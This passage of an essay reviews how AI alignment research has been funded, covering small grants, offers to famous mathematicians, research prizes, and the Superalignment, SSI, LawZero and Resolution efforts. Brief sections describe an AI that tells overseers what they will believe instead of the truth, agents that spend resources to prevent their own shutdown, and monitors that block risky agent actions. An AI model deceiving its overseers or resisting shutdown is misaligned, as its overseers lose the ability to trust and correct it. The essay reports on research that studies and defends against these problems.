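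The Long-Term Future Fund's stipends offered the same freedom, but not the same length or the two years of funding at the end. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", and someone who has to win a renewal in six months has little reason to believe it. A funder could use short grants to find people and long ones to keep them. For example, it could spend $300,000 on ten newcomers, at $30,000 each for six months, and then another $300,000 on the best two, at $60,000 a year each for two and a half years. That would work only if somebody reviewed the work of all ten, which the fund had no time to do in 2019.

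### Living from grant to grant

Short grants also make it hard for researchers to plan their lives. In 2019 the fund answered applications every three to four months, so someone on a six-month stipend had to reapply after two or three months to avoid a gap in pay, with little yet to show. Habryka recognized the problem when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had just left a research group. He wrote that low salaries in the field left people with few savings when a job did not work out, so they had to concentrate on earning money quickly instead of learning what had gone wrong. He barely considered her research in his decision, but said he would look at it much more carefully if she reapplied.

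A more controversial recommendation was to give $20,000 to an instructor who had burned out while working at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. One critic called the grant a sinecure for a member of the community. Another thought that someone with two years in the field should have produced more results. CEA declined to pay, and a private donor funded the grant instead. Habryka expected burnout to remain common in organisations like these. He argued that people were putting everything they had into very hard problems, with little feedback, few managers, and no prospect of the wealth or status that a successful start-up brings. A commenter replied that if burnout was so predictable, preventing it would be an excellent use of money.

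Independent researchers usually have even less guidance, since nobody manages them. Open Philanthropy's advisors thought supervision makes graduate students much more productive, and people new to research probably need it most. But supervision can also create dependence. The researcher John Salvatier asked the fund for money to hire Connor Flexman as a collaborator. Habryka recommended giving the $20,000 directly to Flexman, so that he could work with Salvatier but leave if the partnership wasn't productive.

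Some independent researchers dealt with isolation and low income by living together. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, housed people working on effective altruist projects almost free for up to two years. Its founder put the cost at about $7,500 per person per year, so one $30,000 grant would have covered four people for a year. Habryka liked the idea of a cheap safety net, but worried that young, dedicated people looking for direction would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. He also feared that the hotel might become a closed group in conflict with the wider movement. A former guest answered that most residents already had well-developed views, and said he had felt more isolated at home in Australia. The hotel applied to the fund in the April 2019 round but did not get a grant.

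Most rejected applicants learned little about why they were turned down. The fund promised private feedback to about seven people and offered comments to anyone who asked in the public thread, which meant revealing their rejection to everyone in the field. One applicant, who had requested $12,375 to build a database of researchers, asked for comments there. Habryka promised them within a few days, later apologised for the delay, and then postponed them until the next round. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which was also rejected, suggested that the fund use outside reviewers and let applicants answer questions before it made a decision.

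Detailed feedback could be worth the effort even when an application was rejected. Jeffrey Ladish asked for funding to spend five months studying whether a project to help civilisation recover from a collapse was feasible. Habryka did not recommend a grant, but he explained his doubts at length and listed the questions that could change his mind. Ladish spent a couple of months on the subject anyway, concluded that only governments could do much about it, and moved to other work. He posted his conclusions and his answers to Habryka's questions under the original decision, where other funders could read them.

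## Offers to famous mathematicians and prizes for results

The Long-Term Future Fund gave modest sums to people who were mostly not well known. Some supporters of alignment research wanted instead to offer millions of dollars to someone of undisputed ability. Their usual example was Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has won the Fields Medal. Others wanted to offer prizes for good results rather than pay anyone in advance.

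### Five million dollars for a year

The most detailed plan is by Greg Colbourn, founder of the EA Hotel. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) suggested paying $5 million for a year's full-time work on alignment, whatever the results. The offer would be by invitation only, and could go to every Fields medallist or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team". Contracts could be as short as three months, and fees could go as high as $1 billion. The employer might need compensation too, so Tao might get $10 million and his university $5 million.

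The fellowship would begin with a two-week retreat, and guests could bring their families. The guests would spend the first week reading and the second talking with alignment researchers, and only those who became interested would get the longer offer. They would then work mostly from home without a supervisor, since Colbourn thought it silly to manage such people like junior staff. They would report to the funder in confidence and would not have to publish, in case their results helped someone build a dangerous AI.

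Five million dollars would have paid for about 120 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Colbourn replied that many programmes already looked for promising students, while nobody was recruiting at the very top. He also thought that a lone genius might solve alignment, unlike climate change, because a new source of energy still has to replace the old ones worldwide, whereas a small group could check a proof of safety and apply it to the first superhuman AI. This assumes that a proof could be enough to ensure safety, which Karnofsky had doubted and even Yudkowsky had not claimed.

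### Interest, talent and the missing problem

The most common objection was that famous mathematicians choose problems because they find them interesting. Yudkowsky wrote in an online comment that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he showed up wanting to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky had asked about trying to hire someone like Tao, his advisers had told him that money would not persuade people at that level. He added that MIRI had already verified this with university professors.

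A LessWrong user called P. quoted this reply in June 2022 and complained of not knowing anyone who had tried. P. posted a draft email to Tao and asked for criticism. One reader found it pushy because it told Tao what was important and urgent without giving him any reason to trust the sender. Another pointed out that Tao's blog already attracts cranks who tell him how to spend his time, and that he sensibly ignores them. A third thought that each clumsy approach would use up some of a famous person's patience. P. abandoned the email after hearing that someone with a better chance was about to contact Tao. When a reader later asked what had happened, nobody reported a result.

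The complaint about MIRI was fair, but other people had raised the subject with Tao. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said on a podcast that he hoped to assemble the world's best scientists when advanced AI came close, and that he had told Tao some of this plan, but not all of it.

There is some evidence that high pay attracts mathematicians. Readers of P.'s post mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions and then left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund. The Chinese company Huawei had hired four Fields medallists, but Colbourn noted that all four continued to work close to their earlier research. So a high salary may persuade a mathematician to change employers more easily than subjects. Colbourn hoped that people who did not want luxuries would still want $5 million to found an institute or fund scholarships in their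 own field.

Yudkowsky doubted that the talent would transfer even if the people came. "You cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses," he wrote, and expect great alignment work. A legible genius is someone whose brilliance outsiders can easily verify, usually because they work in a field where it quickly becomes clear whether a result is right. They may do worse in a field without that feedback. Yudkowsky thought they would probably not know where the real difficulties lay. He also thought the funders could not judge their work unless he evaluated all of it himself, which he lacked the stamina to do.

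This fits with his willingness to pay Tao. Someone who comes for the money, unlike someone who turns up wanting to work on alignment, has not already shown an interest in the problem. Colbourn accepted part of the objection. Michael Jordan, the best basketball player of his time, did not become a leading baseball player, and Karnofsky's test of impressive achievements has the same weakness. But a funder who has to choose somebody still does better with a person who has done something extraordinary. Colbourn thought it was past time to test this, and offered to put in a significant share of his own wealth.

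Money was less help with the objection that nobody had a suitable problem to give the mathematicians. A mathematician can start work on a conjecture immediately, but "make superintelligence safe" is not a well-defined mathematical problem. Colbourn considered first paying people to write well-defined problems. He also considered combining the mathematicians' fee with a prize, for example $5 million for a year's work on a specific sub-problem and another $5 million for solving it. He worried that brilliant outsiders might produce clever but irrelevant work that everyone felt obliged to take seriously, or might become interested in building powerful AI instead.

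Colbourn spent more than a year looking for a prestigious backer. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the retreat. He was about to publish in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and effective altruism lost one of its largest sources of money. By the time he did publish, he thought a worldwide halt to AGI development was more urgent.

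The funders had good reasons to refuse the full plan, but weaker ones to refuse the retreat. Two weeks with a dozen eminent guests would have cost a small fraction of one fellowship and shown whether any of them became interested. Colbourn suspected that the funders feared harm, including to the reputation of a field that many academics still considered eccentric.

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

The nearest thing to a trial came from a company. Readers of the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on the theory of quantum computers, asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment. One of P.'s commenters reports that he named a price of $500,000 for a year's leave. But in *OpenAI!*, his June 2022 announcement, Aaronson wrote that money was not his main concern. He wanted a technical question, even a small one, that he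 might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He described his career as "letting myself get nerd-sniped by one puzzle after the next", and said he had a terrible record with subjects he merely felt he ought to work on.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave, which became two. So the complaint that nobody had asked was fair, at least in his case. But he was easier to recruit than most. He had begun his doctorate in AI, had known about Yudkowsky's arguments since about 2005, and had taught Paul Christiano, by then a leading alignment researcher. He said he had kept his distance until systems such as GPT-3 made the subject respectable.

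Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was a way to watermark text. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned to the possible next words. Aaronson replaced the random choice with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. Each word keeps the same chance of appearing, so the writing gets no worse, but someone with the key can test whether a long passage follows the hidden pattern. The method fails if a student has the model write an essay in French and then runs it through a translation program. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing customers to a rival. Google DeepMind adopted a very similar one for its Gemini models.

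Watermarking helps people recognise AI-written text, but it does not stop a superintelligence from pursuing the wrong goal. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson said that nearly all recent progress on that problem had come from trying things on real models. After several years, he still had no "systematic answer" to what a theorist could contribute.

Aaronson explained the difficulty with one of the ideas that had led OpenAI to recruit him. Theorists have proved that a weak but trustworthy checker can force a far more powerful and dishonest machine to reveal whether a mathematical statement is true by asking it the right questions. People would like to question a superintelligence in the same way. But the theorems apply only to statements in precise mathematical form, and nobody can yet write "this AI will be nice" that way. Aaronson suggested that working out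 how to do that might be 90% of the problem.

Aaronson could make progress when somebody else supplied a precise question. Christiano had asked whether there is always a checkable reason when a neural network has a property that would be a wild coincidence in a random one, such as never giving a certain kind of bad output. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for, but they did not answer it.

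OpenAI did not use Aaronson's elegant invention, but alignment research gained a respected theorist. He has stayed in the field, with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group in Austin and recruit students. That is a decent return for a funder who wants to enlarge the field, though a poor one for anyone who hoped a brilliant outsider would see the solution. This is only one case, and Aaronson kept 30% of his time for his quantum research group and students, but it supports the view that the shortage of well-posed problems matters more than the size of the fee.

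### What a great mathematician is worth in 2026

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, which states that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that he had planned to write a post when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had a computer-checked proof. A week later he was overtaken again by an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

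Colbourn's plan would have paid for a rare ability to prove difficult theorems. If a safety question is precise enough to give to Tao, a funder can now give it to an AI system first, for far less than $5 million. The skill Aaronson found lacking is still scarce. It involves turning a vague worry into a precise question and telling whether the resulting theorem means what people hope it means. Some mathematicians are famous for this kind of work. One forum commenter preferred Peter Scholze to Tao because Scholze had built his career on bringing order to areas that lacked settled concepts. Paying such a person to define problems and letting machines attempt the proofs would make more sense today, though AI may learn to define problems too. A year-long contract also looks riskier now that the tools change within months.

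The obstacle that Yudkowsky's advisers described has shrunk, because many mathematicians have become interested in AI safety without being paid to. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving. Tao published Green's post on his blog and supported the letter, but his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign.

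Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone and, according to Cohen's *Wall Street Journal* profile, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026), had stopped taking graduate students who were not engaging with AI. He wants to use mathematicians' formal languages and verification methods. The news story *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) quotes a machine learning professor who compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The comparison makes the same point as Yudkowsky's doubt about legible geniuses.

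Tsimerman thought the best place for him to do this work was inside an AI company. A charity cannot match that by offering a higher fee, because he wanted to be where people build the models. It might instead offer a small institute with a clear purpose. In September, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *The Logic* that a new American organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, had named Tsimerman its scientific director and would develop precise ways to measure the risks of AI. It is too early to judge either appointment by its results, but they suggest that inviting a mathematician who is already worried about AI is a better plan than using money to recruit an unworried one.

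### When a prize attracts work

A prize avoids having to choose the right person, because anyone can enter. For someone who cares only about the money, entering is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose the prize is $50,000, a researcher has a 10% chance of winning it, and an entry takes a month in which the researcher could have earned $6,000. The entry is worth $5,000 on average, so the researcher should stay out. If the prize were $100,000, the entry would be worth $10,000 and the researcher should take part.

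Each new entrant also lowers the others' chances. If equally able people keep joining until entering is no longer worthwhile, their total work will be worth about *q* × *V*, where *q* is the chance that anyone wins and *V* is the prize. If everyone thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will solve a problem before the deadline, a $5 million prize attracts only about $50,000 worth of work. Spending $5 million on salaries buys $5 million worth of work, whether or not the work is good. People also enter contests for fun, for reputation or because they care about the cause, and some badly overestimate their chances, but a large prize for a nearly hopeless problem still attracts much less work than its size suggests.

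The formula also values a 10% chance of $100,000 the same as a certain $10,000. A student who spends $6,000 of their $8,000 savings on a month's work has a 90% chance of ending up with $2,000 and no prize. A professor with a salary can enter at weekends and lose only some free time. Prizes therefore favour people who already have an income, and especially people who have already done the work for another reason.

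A sponsor can soften this by giving many small awards for partial progress, or by paying people while they compete. One commenter under P.'s post described a plan to pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine learning researchers $1 million each for a year, with $100 million more for a solution. The sponsor would spend $100 million if everyone failed and $200 million if someone succeeded, and so would lose most of the protection a prize gives against paying for failure.

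In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. It would do this only after it had built up two years of reserves and its budget had grown to between $3 million and $4 million a year, enough for nine core researchers and their support staff. Hiring staff first was sensible, because someone has to state the questions and judge the answers.

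### Three contests

The AI Alignment Prize was the smallest and least specific of the three main contests. Christiano funded it, and from November 2017 he judged it with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev. They accepted almost any new public work on alignment. The first round drew more than 40 entries, and the judges were pleased enough to raise the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 and divide it among six winners. That averaged less than $375 per entry, too little to justify entering for the money alone.

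The first prize, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant for sorting out the different ways in which a measure stops being useful once someone tries to maximise it. He and a co-author later expanded this helpful work into a paper, but Garrabrant already worked at MIRI, whose donors were paying his salary. The contest did identify a newcomer early in Alex Turner, who won money in later rounds for his research on side effects. The Long-Term Future Fund supported that research a few months afterwards, and he and his colleagues went on to publish it at machine learning conferences. However, entries fell to ten by the fourth round, and the organisers closed the prize in January 2019.

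The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a more focused contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen still see it. They want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" truthfully, but they can reward only answers they believe to be correct. An AI that reports what it knows and an AI that reports what people would believe will give the same answers in every case people can check, and will differ only when the people are wrong.

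The center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that would favour the honest AI. Its staff could judge entries without knowing the solution, by trying to describe a situation in which each method would fail. This got around the shortage of judges who could recognise an answer. A proposal that survives this test might still be wrong, but a single convincing counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, and the author can learn from it.

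The contest drew 197 proposals. The center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. More than a quarter of the entries won something, so a newcomer with a week to spare had a reasonable chance of winning. No proposal solved the problem or earned the top prize. The organisers found some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. The contest therefore did more to find and teach people than to advance the center's own thinking. The center later turned to a more mathematical question, how to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, which led to Christiano's question to Aaronson.

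The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, offered up to $100,000 for the best entry on each of two problems. The problems were how an AI can learn the wrong goal from correct training examples, and how to build a capable AI that will not resist being switched off, known as the shutdown problem. The judges included Nate Soares of MIRI and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the shutdown contest, which is less than one maximum prize. The funder updated that figure in January 2024.

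One winner was Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford. He proved that an agent meeting a few innocent-looking conditions of rational choice will often use up resources to stop people from pressing its off switch, or to make them press it. To drop one of those conditions, he proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, so that they would not use resources to change when they shut down. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained small agents in simple simulated worlds to behave roughly this way. Those agents are very far from a modern language model, but of all the prizewinning ideas this one came closest to what a sponsor hopes for, because someone from another discipline took up a clearly stated problem, won a modest prize, and kept working on it after the contest.

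## Teams built around well-known scientists: Superalignment, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Supporters of alignment research tried to interest famous mathematicians in the problem. Some of the scientists who created modern AI were already worried about it, and since 2023 they have received far more money than any prize offered. Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. He has led OpenAI's Superalignment team and his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, founded the nonprofit LawZero. Both men were clearly able to do important AI research, but their backers had to guess whether that ability would carry over to making AI safe.

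### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Sutskever, then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

OpenAI's existing methods relied on people rating a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. The team therefore wanted to build an AI about as capable as a human alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work on aligning its successors. The researchers would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They would also train some misaligned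 models on purpose to test whether their methods caught them. They would count the problem as solved only when they had convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI also set a deadline, and few funders in this field have set either a deadline or a standard of success that outsiders would apply.

The team's best-known paper, published that December, used two existing models to imitate people supervising a superintelligence more capable than they are. The team had a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 then did about as well as GPT-3.5, which was far better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels. This showed that a weak supervisor can bring out some of a stronger model's capabilities, but the experiment could not show what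 would happen if the stronger model were trying to mislead its supervisor.

The team never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with it who are cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It got a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after he resigned that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

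The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Even at 20% a year, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of the original amount is a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

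In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the Superalignment team found it harder to get chips after that, though another said it had struggled from the start. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more. He formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August.

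OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in public that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with more effort put into models under development and less into theories about future ones. That is a defensible way to do research, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't get the chips. The wording of the 2023 announcement gives OpenAI a better defence. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, and less than one of the four years had passed, so it could still have kept its word by spending heavily later. Since nobody had defined the pledge, outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

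The Superalignment team no longer exists, but its main idea is still in use, and AI agents now do some alignment research on well-defined problems. The team's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it planned to release no products before then. It would therefore have no customers to please and no product launches that would take chips away from research, which were the pressures Leike complained about at OpenAI.

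In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and other venture capital firms at a valuation of $5 billion, and it reportedly raised another $2 billion in March 2025, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) puts the 2025 valuation at $32 billion. By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

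These investors bought a share in whatever Sutskever might discover. SSI had no revenue, and LinkedIn listed 33 people working there in July 2026, so the 2025 valuation of $32 billion comes to almost $1 billion per person. An investor who thought SSI had a 1% chance of succeeding would need success to be worth $3.2 trillion to justify that price. But investors can also make money without a discovery, by selling to somebody more optimistic. SSI had not published anything when it reached the $32 billion valuation, yet those who bought in September 2024 had multiplied their money about sixfold on paper.

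It is less clear that SSI's investors were paying for alignment research. In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever argued that the field was returning to an age of research after five years in which companies mainly made their models bigger. He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people. They can excel at a task and then fail when the setting changes, and he doubts that more data and chips will fix this. A machine that generalised as well as a person might learn human values more reliably, so research on generalisation could help with safety. But it would be at least as useful to a company that cared only about capability, and SSI's investors would profit whether or not it improved safety.

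In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. The companies did not disclose the terms, but several newspapers put the investment at $5 billion. Nvidia said it had made the deal after looking closely at SSI's confidential research. This is the best evidence outsiders have that SSI has found something, because Nvidia employs people who can judge such research. But the deal also won Nvidia a customer from a competitor, since SSI had mostly used Google's chips until then (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). And Nvidia had more reason to ask whether the research would repay a large investment in computing than whether the resulting AI would be safe.

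SSI published no research in its first two years, and for most of that time its website held little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz then wrote that he had tried an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release, and many people guessed it was SSI's. 机器之心 considered this plausible but unconfirmed. A release would let outsiders test Sutskever's work for the first time. It would also give SSI customers and competitors, which the original plan was meant to avoid.

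### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that it had more than 15 researchers and $30 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn and one of the philanthropic organisations of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Coefficient Giving and the Gates Foundation also became donors, and the Gates grant brought the total to over $35 million, according to LawZero.

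The money pays for a system that Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would predict and explain things but have no goals and take no actions. Language models begin by learning to imitate human writing. A model trained on thousands of posts praising a useless remedy learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would treat the posts as evidence to explain, and might infer that people praised the remedy because they recovered anyway or because someone paid them. It would then estimate the probability that the remedy works. LawZero hopes to use it to speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents and study the risks of AI.

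As an overseer, Scientist AI would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to do harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. Suppose an agent wants to delete some files. Scientist AI thinks there is a 98% chance that they are temporary and a 2% chance that they are a hospital's only copy of its records. A system that acted on its best guess would see no danger. Scientist AI would report a 2% risk of serious harm, and with a limit of 0.1% the guardrail would block the deletion. (These numbers are invented.)

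The limit has to be very low for agents that work for a long time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit of one in a million per action reduces that to about 0.1%. But the guardrail would then have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. If it couldn't, it would either let dangerous actions through or block so many harmless ones that people would switch it off.

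Much of this resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky proposed in 2012, and like that tool, it would have to work out which consequences matter to people. But Bengio assumes that companies will build agents anyway, and he wants to give them a way to check what the agents do. This would work only if companies chose to use it or governments required them to.

A predictor can also acquire something like a goal by accident. If a widely trusted program forecasts a run on a bank, the forecast may cause the run. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it may learn to favour predictions that make themselves come true. LawZero therefore has to show that training won't produce hidden aims. In July 2026 it released a paper that sets out a mathematical framework for this and makes the case for what LawZero calls a "disinterested" AI. It announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*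 (2026). A proof of this kind applies to any system that satisfies its assumptions, but somebody still has to show that a large neural network trained on real data satisfies them. Karnofsky had the same worry about proofs of Friendliness.

That paper is LawZero's most substantial public result so far. At the launch, the team planned to test Scientist AI on open-source models for 18 to 24 months before approaching companies and regulators, according to Particle News. On that schedule, the tests should finish between December 2026 and June 2027. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still in development.

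Governments have been willing to fund LawZero before seeing the tests. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. In September Canada and Germany announced joint funding of "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, as LawZero (2026) described it, though some headlines left out the "up to". The full sum would be roughly six times what LawZero had raised from donors. The funding will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

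### Who controls the work

| | Superalignment | SSI | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss the leader | OpenAI's executives and board | The board and whoever holds the voting shares | A board of six, including Bengio |
| Who sees the research | Colleagues, and the public when OpenAI publishes | Staff and chosen investors | Staff and affiliated researchers, and the public when LawZero publishes |
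| What happens when safety and profit conflict | Executives decide how to divide the chips | No conflict until there is something to sell, then the owners decide | No shareholders to pay, but funders have aims of their own |

Some alignment research is best done inside an AI company because it needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, which independent researchers can rarely get. OpenAI made this argument when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created, though it also wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside such companies. A company team can also put a successful method straight into products that people use.

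Superalignment shows the weakness of this arrangement. OpenAI funded the team, housed it and was the main judge of its work, and any chip it gave the team was unavailable for its other projects. No outside donor had a contract to enforce. OpenAI's pledge of computing power would have been worth more if the company had promised a number of chip-hours each quarter and let an auditor report whether the team received them. Instead, the public heard about the shortage from anonymous staff, who were taking a risk because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he was embarrassed by it.

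Investors can supply more money than any donor. SSI's $7 billion is several times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on the whole field in 2026, and it came with permission to work for years without a product. But this freedom depends on the investors' patience. They cannot easily dismiss Sutskever, because his reputation is most of what they paid for. That protects his research from interference, but it also means few people could stop him if he were wrong about what is safe. If SSI builds something very powerful, its investors will want to sell it, perhaps before the researchers are ready.

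LawZero is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and it says this structure keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures", according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, but it added a for-profit subsidiary when it could not raise the billions it needed to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. LawZero has turned to public money for its computing, so Canada and Germany may soon supply most of its budget. Canada's AI minister praised the grant for strengthening "sovereign AI capacity" and for making AI safe "on Canadian terms". None of this conflicts with safety yet, but a government that is paying to build a national industry may lose interest if the research leads to a warning instead of a product.

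LawZero's board offers a real check on its founder, at least on paper. Bengio is one of six directors, and Sam Ramadori, who used to run a company that makes buildings more energy-efficient, handles operations. The other directors are Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the institute Bengio founded; and John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce (LawZero, 2026). They are well qualified to judge budgets and management, but none of them made a career in AI research, so they would need outside advice to decide that Bengio's science was failing. LawZero lists several possible advisers, including the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

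### Whether a reputation carries over

Sutskever and Leike described aligning superintelligence as fundamentally a machine learning problem, and urged successful researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. If they were right, Sutskever and Bengio are much more likely to succeed than a mathematician who has to learn a new subject. But Yudkowsky thinks existing methods miss the hardest part of the problem, in which case long experience with them may be worth little.

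So far, scientific fame has been a good predictor of who gets money, staff and attention. At OpenAI it even helped the Superalignment team get chips, though the team lost its best advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work. These teams have much less to show on alignment itself. Superalignment closed after ten months, SSI was silent for its first two years, and LawZero has yet to show that its theory works on a powerful model.

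A funder also can't rely on reputation to decide which famous scientist to believe. Sutskever wants to go straight to superintelligence and make it safe along the way. Bengio thinks that giving powerful AI its own goals is the central danger, and wants to build a system without any. Both helped create deep learning, so a funder choosing between them has to look at their arguments. LawZero has published a mathematical argument that other researchers can check for mistakes. SSI's investors had to rely on Sutskever's record and what he was willing to show them.

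## The $160 million grant to Resolution, 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had launched the month before. According to Pirate Wires (2026), this was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. Resolution's founders are known largely for their work on alignment, whereas Sutskever, Bengio and Tao became known for other work.

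Geoffrey Irving leads the organisation. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and before that he worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the practice of training models on human ratings of the models' answers. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The other founders are Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. The founders first called the organisation Sequent but changed the name two weeks later because, Irving said, a friend had just launched a start-up with the same name. They want to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

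### What "higher confidence" means

AI companies mostly test a model, correct the faults they find and test again. Resolution accepts that this works but argues that it gives little insight into when it will stop working. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it runs a long project in the outside world. The founders use "higher confidence" to mean a principled reason, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to such projects. They would like a proof of safety but do not expect one.

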